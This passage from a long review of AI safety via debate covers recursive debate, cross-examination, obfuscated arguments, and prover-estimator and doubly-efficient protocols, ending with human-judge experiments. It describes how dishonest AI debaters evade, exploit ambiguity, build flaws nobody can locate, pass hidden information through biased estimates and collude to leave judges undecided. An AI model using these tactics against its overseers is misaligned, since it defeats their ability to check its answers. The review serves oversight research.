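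The next format was recursive, meaning that each new round concerned one disputed claim from the round before. In a round, each debater supports a position with two to four claims totaling no more than 250 characters, then objects to the other's argument. A debater can either challenge an objection or concede it, in which case it becomes part of the argument. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, and the rounds continue until nobody challenges anything or the debate reaches a depth limit. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

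This makes evasion harder, because the debate moves to the disputed claim even if the dishonest debater would rather avoid it. Concession also helps imperfect debaters, who can accept a correction without giving up the whole answer. But debaters also have a reason to raise bad objections under these rules. Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding. They told judges to treat a conceded objection as one they would probably have accepted, though they were fairly sure this was not quite right either.

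The iceberg argument has two steps: the iceberg's displacement increases, and therefore the water spills over. Under recursion, the honest debater must choose which step to attack. If she attacks the first, her opponent says he meant the displacement of the ice alone, which does increase. If she attacks the second, he says he meant the displacement of the ice and air together, and an increase in that would make the water spill over. No single reading makes both steps true, but the judge is looking mainly at one step and finds nothing wrong with it.

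Recursion can hide a flaw that lies between two claims, such as a change in what a word means. The honest debater can point out the change, but she has only a few words to do it, and the judge already finds displacement confusing. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. Judges can't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters limited to 250 characters are ambiguous too.

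Recursion also requires an honest debater to know which claim is false. If she knows only that the conclusion is wrong, she has to guess. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims too hard for anyone to check.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. The system saves a copy of a debater right after it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy, in up to 200 characters, what the statement meant, and quote the answer to the judge. The copy hasn't seen the later debate, so it doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack and can't choose the convenient meaning.

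In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or the volume of the ice alone.

- If the copy usually answers "the ice alone", she attacks the second step, because more ice under water doesn't mean that the total has increased.
- If it usually answers "ice and air", she attacks the first step, because the total has not increased.
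- If it gives different answers at different times, she shows the judge the contradiction.
- If it refuses to answer, she rephrases the question and then shows the judge the refusals. Barnes and colleagues only hoped that this would be enough.

Cross-examination therefore restores much of the fixed target that commitment gave the honest player in the pixel game. If debaters have unlimited computing power, it also expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed to help in practice too, but they based this on several examples, not a measured win rate.

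Weak debaters may have trouble with the rules because they let a debater ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. This catches a liar with no settled meaning, but it also catches an honest debater who is occasionally confused. If a copy of an honest debater gives a bad answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Showing the judge all ten answers would fix most of this, since one odd answer in ten looks different from an even split. A commenter on the writeup raised the related problem that a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest copies are likely to disagree.

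The questioner also has to recognise which answer is useful. Barnes and colleagues assumed that two copies of the same debater know the same things, so the honest one can predict what the dishonest one will say. Another commenter objected that each copy may have put its effort into its own side of the case. Irving and colleagues had earlier proposed letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while it works. This would make deliberate lies easy to discover, "if not to refute". It would help less with sincere mistakes, because a debater that is sincerely mistaken has no intention to deceive for the other to find.

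Training could also become unstable. Each debater has an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent, which may be a copy of itself, while staying consistent with its own saved copies. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move but cannot coordinate secretly. They thought this game had no equilibrium.

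Human debaters can't be copied, so experiments with people need a substitute. Barnes and colleagues suggested that when an answer surprises the questioner, both debaters could go back to the earlier round, fix the meaning and replay from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. They also suggested, but had not tried, teams of two. If one side suspects an opponent of changing an answer, the opponent's partner, who has seen only the earlier rounds, answers the same question. The accuser's partner then guesses which answer came from whom, and a correct guess wins the debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose has a reason to make an accusation.

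*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a formal protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that sets a numerical limit on an honest debater's error. One debater claims that a long piece of reasoning probably ends in "yes", and at each step states the probability that the next bit of the reasoning is 1. That bit is then drawn using random numbers from independent copies of both debaters, so that neither debater can steer the draw. The opponent may stop at any step and dispute the stated probability, and the judge settles the dispute by sampling that step many times. The first debater loses if its estimate is off by at least 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up and K limits how much small errors in the steps can change the result. When K is 1, the margin is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. An honest debater has to stay within that margin at every step,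 and the judge needs roughly 20 million samples or more to settle one dispute. The protocol shows what is possible in principle, but its guarantees don't cover debaters who are only roughly right.

Widening the margin would have a drawback, because a strategic debater can use whatever tolerance an honest one needs. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can bias its estimates slightly, still win, and pass the judge information unrelated to the question. The amount of such information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

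### Judging as if one debater were honest

The 2019 instruction to assume that one debater is perfectly honest makes judging simpler. A judge can look for evidence of a lie, which is much easier than weighing two whole cases against each other, and can treat anything both debaters agree on as true. Treating agreement as truth is risky when the debaters are weak, because two copies of the same model share many false beliefs, and the judge would accept all of them.

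When both debaters lie, the assumption might leave no reward for lying less, unless, as a commenter argued, whoever lies more often gets caught first. To test that reply, suppose two debaters speak simultaneously, one lies in 20% of its statements and the other in 10%, and every lie gets caught. In a given round, only the more frequent liar lies with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, only the other lies with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and both lie with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. At least one lie is therefore caught in 28% of rounds. The more frequent liar is exposed first in 0.18 / 0.28 = 64% of cases, the other in 29%, and both together in 7%.

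The reply works when debaters catch every lie, because a debater who lies less often then wins more often, and training can reinforce honesty. Over four rounds, the debater who lies more often is exposed first about 26 percentage points more often than the other.

Weak debaters catch fewer lies. If they catch one in five, the worse liar still accounts for 66% of first exposures, but 78% of four-round debates end without any exposure, so the 26-point difference shrinks to about 7 points. That difference also depends on both debaters' lies being equally easy to catch. If the worse liar hides its lies well enough that each one is half as likely to be caught, the difference vanishes. Training rewards a debater for having fewer lies caught, so it rewards better concealment as much as greater honesty.

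A judge searching for lies will also take an honest debater's mistakes for lies. Suppose an honest but careless debater makes a detectable error in 10% of its statements, while a careful liar with a well-hidden flaw in its argument makes one in 5%. By the same calculation, the honest debater is exposed first in 66% of cases and the liar in 31%, so the rule that helps the less dishonest of two liars usually makes the honest debater lose here.

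A designer can reduce this problem by telling judges to ask whether an exposed error affects the answer. This removes some of the incentive to avoid small lies, but that seems acceptable if weak honest debaters would otherwise lose over slips. Irving and colleagues also suggested that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. An honest debater could then offer a shaky argument without risking the whole debate on it. However, judges can learn little about overconfidence from one debate, since a claim made with 80% confidence should turn out false one time in five. Irving and colleagues also noted that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

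### Rewarding admissions of ignorance

Weak debaters often won't know the answer, and under the basic rules they have to guess. Irving and colleagues proposed that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In their holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. If the question is who wins a long board game and the debate allows only 100 moves, Alice can claim that the game will take too long to settle, and prove it by delaying her loss while Bob tries to win quickly.

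The requirement to justify the plea prevents debaters from claiming ignorance about everything, but only if the opponent can show that a question has an answer. Suppose a weak opponent can show this one time in ten and the judge accepts every plea that goes unrebutted. Pleading ignorance then wins 90% of the time, compared with 70% for true answers in the earlier model. Both debaters will learn to plead ignorance even when they know the answer. Irving and colleagues observed that researchers would notice this. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should admit ignorance but its opponent can't win by pointing that out.

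Alternatively, a designer could fix the reward for saying "I don't know". If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, for example, the debater who says it could get 0.6 and the opponent 0.4. No one then has to argue about whether the ignorance is justified. In the earlier model with b = 0.1 and a flaw-finding rate of 0.6, true answers win 70% of the time and false ones 50%. A debater who thinks its answer is correct with probability p therefore expects 0.7p + 0.5(1 − p) from giving it, which is more than the reward for "I don't know" when p is above 0.5. Raising that reward to 0.66 moves the threshold to 0.8.

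Rewarding debaters for saying "I don't know" works only while the honesty advantage is positive. To discourage false answers without discouraging true ones, the reward has to be higher than the win rate of false answers and lower than that of true ones. At a flaw-finding rate of 0.1, true answers win 70% of the time and false ones 75%, so any reward high enough to deter answers the debater knows are false also deters true ones. At this stage, the reward can keep debaters silent, which is better than training them to lie, but it can't teach them to answer honestly.

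### Graded scores

If only winning counts, a debater who is behind has nothing to lose by taking risks. Irving and colleagues compared this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. In a debate, the risky move might be to search for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or to tell a bold lie.

They suggested that the judge could instead give one debater a score a between −1 and 1 and the other −a. Suppose a debater will score −0.4 if it stays honest. If it lies, it has a 20% chance of scoring +0.2 and an 80% chance of scoring −0.8. If only winning counts, lying raises its chance of winning from 0 to 20%, so it lies. With graded scores, lying lowers its expected score from −0.4 to −0.6, so it stays honest. These numbers are invented. A lie that usually goes undetected would help the debater under either rule.

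Graded scores could also supply the missing reward when both debaters are dishonest, because a judge can score a debater slightly higher for being slightly less misleading. This would matter most early in training, when few debates have a fully honest side.

In return, the judge has to say by how much one debater was better, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the subject than saying who won. Irving and colleagues admitted it was unclear how to ask people for such scores. A debater who is already winning would also gain by exaggerating, since a larger margin now earns a larger reward. The judge's sense of the margin may depend more on confidence and fluency than on substance. An alternative is to collect win-or-loss verdicts from several judges and use the share of votes as the score. This takes more judging time, and it measures how many judges a debater convinced. If most judges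 share a misconception, a debater who flatters it gets a high score, and adding more judges will not correct that.

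## Handling arguments that neither debater can check

In most debate protocols, an argument stands if the opponent can't show what is wrong with it. This works if the opponent finds every flaw, as the 2018 theory assumes. When debaters are limited, an argument may go unrefuted because it is sound or because nobody could find the flaw, and the judge can't tell which. Rejecting every argument that can't be shown to be sound is no better, since a liar could then defeat any long argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

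Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem. They ran into it in one of their 2019 physics debates, about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes than from the other. Beth Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident that without friction, water would squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. A sound argument for the other answer would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy. But the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which assumes that no energy is lost and implies that a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. This seemed to mean that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther.

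Barnes, as the honest debater, was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was mistaken. She could have asked the judge to compare it with the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler and perhaps more convincing. But recursion is meant to let the judge decide one small claim instead of weighing two whole arguments, and she couldn't identify a small claim for the judge to decide.

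### Choosing halves at random

The same thing can happen when debaters count. Suppose they are debating how many numbers in a large range have some property. They can count exactly only within small intervals, 1,024 of which make up the range, and have a rough estimate for anything larger. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. When he has to split the range, he estimates the count for each half and adds 4 to each. At the next split he adds 2 to each quarter, and then 1 to each eighth. After that there are fewer extras than pieces, so some of his counts can be correct. When the pieces are small enough to check, about 8 of the 1,024 counts are wrong.

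The honest debater knows that the total is false, but her estimates are too rough to show which half to attack, so she chooses at random. On average, each choice discards half of the remaining errors. After ten choices, one interval remains, and the chance that it is one of the 8 wrong ones is 8/1,024, or about 0.8%, so the liar wins about 99.2% of debates.

Defending the true total isn't easy either, because the honest debater would also have to guess how it divides between the halves.

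### Obfuscated arguments

A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose. They had kept testing recursive debate with human debaters and judges, adding rules against evasion, ambiguity and other tactics as these came up. Judges had to answer all five questions correctly on a test of attention and critical reasoning, and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but didn't know the subject. Barnes and Christiano couldn't fix the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaws neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both suspect they exist.

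An obfuscated argument has many steps, of which only a few are wrong. To defend a false answer F, a dishonest debater picks a related claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these statements is false, but a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't say which. The dishonest debater then defends each statement in much the same way, using new claims that are about 50% likely to be true. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and exactly one is false. The honest debater can say only that each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

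Barnes and Christiano gave a simple example using RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater runs a standard test showing that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if that is infeasible. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to work, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the test, so failing to find one proves little. Their physics examples gave the judge no such clue.

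Telling judges to penalise long or unclear arguments would also penalise honest ones, because honest arguments about hard questions are often long and unclear. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions, they had about 30 statements with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident of a statement to favour the honest side. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent statements, it has a 74% chance of holding when each statement is 99% likely to be true, but only a 29% chance when each is 96% likely. A judge who doesn't know physics would have to tell these two levels of likelihood apart to decide whether to believe the argument.

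A difference between an argument and the debater's real reasons also doesn't show that the argument is obfuscated. Experts often rely on concepts and experience that the judge lacks, so even an honest expert has to construct a different argument for the judge. One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated, but the reply was that her reasons for thinking so may be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, but a judge can't check that feeling.

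There is better evidence that such arguments exist than there is about how often they win. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied. But they gave no win rates, and they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in them.

Obfuscation makes the rate at which a debater finds flaws depend partly on the opponent. A dishonest debater can lower that rate by choosing a form of argument that neither side can check, even if both are highly competent. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may only be able to trust arguments in which random checking would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. Such an argument is either small enough to check or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Later theoretical work has developed both possibilities.

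### Doubly-efficient debate

In the counting example, the liar never has to write down all 1,024 counts. He invents a count only when his opponent chooses that piece. Doubly-efficient debate, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, can prevent this by making him write everything out. The version with cross-examination has three steps.

1. Alice writes out her whole argument.
2. Bob reads it and either accepts it or names one step that he thinks is wrong.
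3. The judge checks only that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

Bob can check each step against the few earlier steps it uses, so he no longer has to guess which half contains an error. In the counting example, he would check up to 1,024 small intervals, counting each one exactly, and would be certain to find an error.

The theorem covers any question that a known procedure can answer in T steps. An honest debater on either side can win with work roughly proportional to T log T, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. If Alice must first find something, such as a plan, the theorem limits the work of defending it but not of finding it.

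For questions on which people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the protocol from the previous section, in which Alice states a probability at each step. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that a person would call it clearly flawed with probability 3/4. Bob challenges this estimate, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if 74 out of 100 call the study clearly flawed, and Bob wins if only 40 do. (These numbers are invented, and the formal protocol requires many more raters.) The theorem for this version guarantees that a correct Alice who follows the protocol wins at least 60% of the time, and an incorrect one wins at most 40%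 of the time if Bob follows it. The honesty advantage is therefore at least 20 percentage points, and repeating the debate widens it.

The debaters must write out an argument that a person could check, and they must also predict human judgment very accurately at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

K, from the previous section, limits how much small changes in uncertain judgments can affect the conclusion. If the probability of each human judgment shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kε. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all succeed needs a large K, because lowering each step's chance of success from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chain's to 37%. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the protocol saves much human effort only when K is well below the square root of T, which is about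 32 for a 1,000-step argument.

Debaters in training will often fail to check steps correctly. Suppose Bob recognises each error with probability 20%. If there are 8 errors, he notices at least one 83% of the time, compared with a 0.8% chance of reaching one by choosing halves at random. Alice can no longer reduce Bob's chance of noticing an error by lengthening the argument, provided he reads all of it.

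Longer arguments still make Bob's task harder because they produce more false alarms. If he also mistakes 1% of sound steps for errors, he will flag about 10 sound steps in the counting example and, on average, 1.6 of the 8 wrong ones. He can challenge only one step. If he picks at random from those he flagged, he will pick a real error about 14% of the time, so he has to learn which of his suspicions are strongest.

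A weak but honest Alice has a similar problem. If she makes a mistake in 0.1% of her steps, 64% of her 1,024-step arguments contain at least one mistake, and a good opponent will beat all of those. In the earlier model, the fraction e of flawed honest arguments would be 0.64, and the part of the honesty advantage that comes from finding flaws would shrink by almost two thirds.

Requiring everything to be written out also limits which questions the protocol can handle. A programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the discussion of *Debate update*, a reader suggested that both debaters write out their arguments and quote each other's. According to the reply, this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but it works only for arguments short enough to write down.

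### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol for longer arguments that keeps recursion but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to show where Bob's estimates are wrong. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

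The debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw picks yes or no with that probability, and Alice receives a small payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims and predicts whether Bob's estimate for the whole claim was too high or too low.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim than he gave before, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction correctly and loses it otherwise.
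4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the lowest level, a person judges the claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between that verdict and Bob's estimate, depending on whether she predicted its direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The payoffs grow by a constant factor ρ from one level to the next, so a debater loses more for an error exposed late than for one exposed early.

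Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim has a 0% chance of being true and that each subclaim has a 90% chance, because exactly one is false and it is equally likely to be any of them. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 3. She then picks a subclaim and predicts that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to name the false subclaim, and Alice would win nine times out of ten.

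The theorem shows that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her way of splitting the claim is stable, a condition explained below, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, including a dishonest one, Bob has a strategy that limits her average earnings to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. So if training reaches the point where Bob responds nearly as well as possible and Alice has chosen her best strategy with that in mind, she answers almost all questions correctly.

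Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's. The extra amount depends on how many subclaims there are, but not on how hard they are. The proof's upper bound grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the example above is better suited to explaining the protocol than to running it.

The first version of the theorem, from 2025, was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three further authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version gives the corrected theorem.

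### Stability

A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most ε. This has to hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. Reversing the conclusion would require overturning a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. If ten subclaims must all be true, a single error reverses the conclusion, and ρ is 10. A majority of 50 studies out of 99 is even less stable, with ρ = 50.

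Honest provers need stability because estimators can lie too. Suppose instead that all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. Bob can give the same estimates as before, 0% for the claim and 90% for each subclaim. Alice then exposes an error of only 0.1, although Bob was completely wrong about the claim. If they split again, he can spread his doubt over a hundred statements and be wrong by only 0.01 on each. After five splits he is wrong by 0.00001. If the payments assume ρ = 4, Alice earns only that amount, whereas an honest Bob would have had to pay her about 0.00024 for her correct answer. Very small mistakes in Bob's estimates could hide a reward of that size. If the split really has ρ = 4, Bob must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some subclaim to deny a true claim, and Alice can profit from that error.

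Without stability the protocol is less useful but still safe, since Bob can beat false arguments whether or not they are stable. Alice also needs to find only one stable argument for her answer, even if most are unstable. But a prover in training may know only one way to argue for a true answer, and if that way is unstable, she will get almost no reward for being right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* expects real arguments to be stable when many pieces of uncertain evidence support the conclusion, as in empirical science and law, but not in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. It suggests that future protocols could have a computer check the mathematical parts and leave the rest to debate.

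In their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that even honest arguments in an empirical science could fail because of an error in any one of many statements. But they published only a few examples, and their debaters had no reason to look for stable arguments. A prover who is rewarded more for stability might add independent lines of evidence, just as a programmer writes several tests that would each catch the same bug.

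### What an estimator has to learn

In prover-estimator debate, Bob must give accurate and consistent probabilities, though he doesn't need to find flaws. Suppose he gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true but forgets to say that exactly one is false. If he treats them as independent, his estimates imply a 35% chance that all ten are true, though he has just put that chance at 0%. With ρ = 4 and two splits, this mistake gives Alice a reward of about 0.022 in the first round, compared with only 1/64, or about 0.016, if he had answered correctly.

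Bob's early mistakes can also teach Alice to give false answers. Only the reward in step 1 depends directly on whether she says yes or no, and it favours agreeing with Bob. Suppose the true answer is no but Bob thinks yes is 70% likely. Alice gets 0.7/64 on average for saying yes and 0.3/64 for saying no. She can gain from Bob's mistake in later rounds whichever she says, so false answers earn her more than true ones whenever Bob thinks the false answer is more likely. The later rounds do push Bob towards the truth, but only if Alice can find his errors.

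The order of training therefore matters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob, the estimator, several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns only from debates in which he has adapted to her. It also suggests getting Bob's probabilities by sampling a language model several times or by using the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.

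The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not how to train one or that training will find one. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by gradually correcting his estimates, and each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. For the same reason, a designer can't rely on Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked unless Bob is already responding well. An Alice who gives false answers to an inconsistent Bob can receive as much reward as an honest Alice does with a good Bob.

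The protocol does have one advantage over ordinary debate when critics are weak. In the experiment described earlier, a critic learned to condemn every proposal. An estimator who did that would lose to an honest prover, because the prover could pick a true subclaim that the estimator had given a low probability and gain the difference, provided that the judge ruled on it correctly.

### Checking a random part

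*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* simplifies Bob's task. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims, and she loses immediately if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that one. A person judges the last subclaim.

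Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers support a conclusion, when most don't. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as supporting it. If Bob checks a random paper from those she counted, he has at least a 25% chance of catching her. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, misreporting a single paper could have changed the majority, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it. He could then object that the argument was too sensitive to small errors.

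Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, or even estimate how likely each one is to be true. This should suit a weak critic, because he could leave the calculation to a computer program. But the protocol assumes everyone already agrees on a simple rule for combining the subclaims, such as a majority vote. Most verbal arguments don't come with such a rule, and a weak debater who had to supply one could easily get it wrong.

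Random checking also needs many repetitions. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the protocol guarantees only a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer in one run, so a liar could win 98.4% of single runs. It takes about 190 runs to catch her with 95% probability. But if 1% of an honest prover's runs end at a subclaim she got wrong, she has an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190. A designer could let her lose a few runs, but the judge would then need many more runs to distinguish an honest prover's 1% loss rate from a liar's 1.6%.

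A better protocol of the same kind would still have this problem, because the proven minimum number of queries to human judgment is roughly proportional to ρ^d. When ten subclaims must all be true at each of three levels, that is about 1,000 queries, as many as checking everything would take. The proof suggests that the need for stability is a real limit on which long arguments debate can verify, rather than a peculiarity of prover-estimator debate.

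### What remains untested

None of the papers that introduced these three protocols reports an experiment in which language models learned to follow them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* doesn't test whether its protocol is easier to train than prover-estimator debate. The stability assumption also needs testing on real arguments. A designer could start with arguments for answers known to be true, change a few subclaims at a time, and ask experts whether the conclusion would still hold.

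The theorems also treat human judgment as the standard of truth at the lowest level, so they do not protect against mistakes that most people would make. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists systematic human error among the problems it leaves unsolved.

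## Testing human judges who do not know the subject

Only experiments can show how often human judges are right about a subject they don't know, and how much this depends on the debaters' skill.

### What a good test needs

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed that each experiment should test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If the debaters are poor liars, the honest debater will win even if a practised liar could fool the judge. Irving and Askell therefore wanted debaters to practise against each other and experimenters to keep those who won most often, though there might still be a better lie that nobody had found. Tests with unpractised debaters are also useful because they show what a judge would reward early in training, though not what the same judge would reward later.

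Irving and Askell also listed conditions that the task should meet:

- The experimenters know the right answer independently of the debate.
- The wrong answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the right one in advance.
- The debaters know more than the judge.
- A complete argument for the right answer is too long to fit in the debate. Otherwise one debater could write out a proof, and the opponent would make no difference.
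- The judge can check some facts. Nobody could usefully debate the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw.
- Nothing apart from the arguments gives the liar away, such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to make something up.
- There are enough questions, judges and debaters to get statistically meaningful results.

Ideally the task would also be realistic, and it might target a known bias. The first two conditions conflict to some extent, because a question with an undisputed answer often has no plausible wrong answer.

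No AI system could yet hold such a debate, so people had to play all three parts. People differ from AI debaters in ways that can distort the result. In one prototype, two people saw a photo of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and a single pixel from each of them. The honest player usually won, but a judge could also expose the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details that quickly. An AI system might not find it hard, so Irving and Askell were wary of the result. Experts may also have practice only in telling the truth about their subject, which makes them weak opponents when they have to lie.

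The experts' debate described earlier, over whether the classes P and BPP are probably equal, shows another way a test can go wrong. The debaters could show the judge a small part of a mathematical definition from Wikipedia, but no page that answered the question.

To hide any signs of lying, the debaters wrote the debate with very little input from the one lay person present and planned to show the transcript to several others. This precaution helped the liar win, since a judge who hardly speaks can't reveal a misunderstanding. In the next debate, one judge asked questions and a separate group of judges read the finished transcript. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a debater who knows exactly what is wrong with a false answer can still fail to explain it to a particular judge.

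### Two experiments that found no benefit

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a very short form of debate on many more judges. The questions came from a draft of QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced freelance writers read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one, using at most 500 characters plus one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they argued for. The bonus was $0.10 for a correct answer and $0.50 for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

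The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could look through the story during that time. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had quotations from both sides, and in a third they had the story, the quotations and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. The conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Three workers judged each question in each condition, or roughly 4,400 judgments per condition, so a benefit of more than a few percentage points from the arguments would probably have shown up.

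Workers who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the quotations had been more accurate, but accuracy did not depend on whether they said they had read the arguments. Of the 91 who replied, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after finding them misleading. Judges were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in the argument for it, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones.

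Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side responded to the other. They tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten writers added counterarguments to the existing arguments, again with quotations. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the better half and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges could also abstain, and the scoring made this worthwhile when they were less than 60% sure, a threshold later raised to 75%. Their verdicts after the second round were as follows.

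| Abstain if less than | Shown besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either rule. With only sixteen judges, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but it provides no evidence that one more round would have made debate work. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result either. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counterarguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and those for correct answers scored higher.

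### Skilled debaters and an active judge

A year later, Michael and colleagues got a positive result with questions from the same collection. Their judges couldn't read the story at all, and they chose the right answer 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and most of the others belonged to the research team. The researchers used only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that everyone got right with unlimited time. They also left out questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences.

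Each debater wrote up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software had verified. The judge could ask questions, state an interpretation for the debaters to correct, or demand that one side prove something. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue.

Each debater was also rewarded with a score, the logarithm of the final probability that the judge gave their answer. This is a practical way to get the graded scores that Irving and colleagues wanted but didn't know how to ask for. A drawback for self-play is that the two debaters' scores don't add up to a constant. Their sum is highest when the judge ends at 50%, so two copies of one model could do better jointly by leaving the judge undecided.

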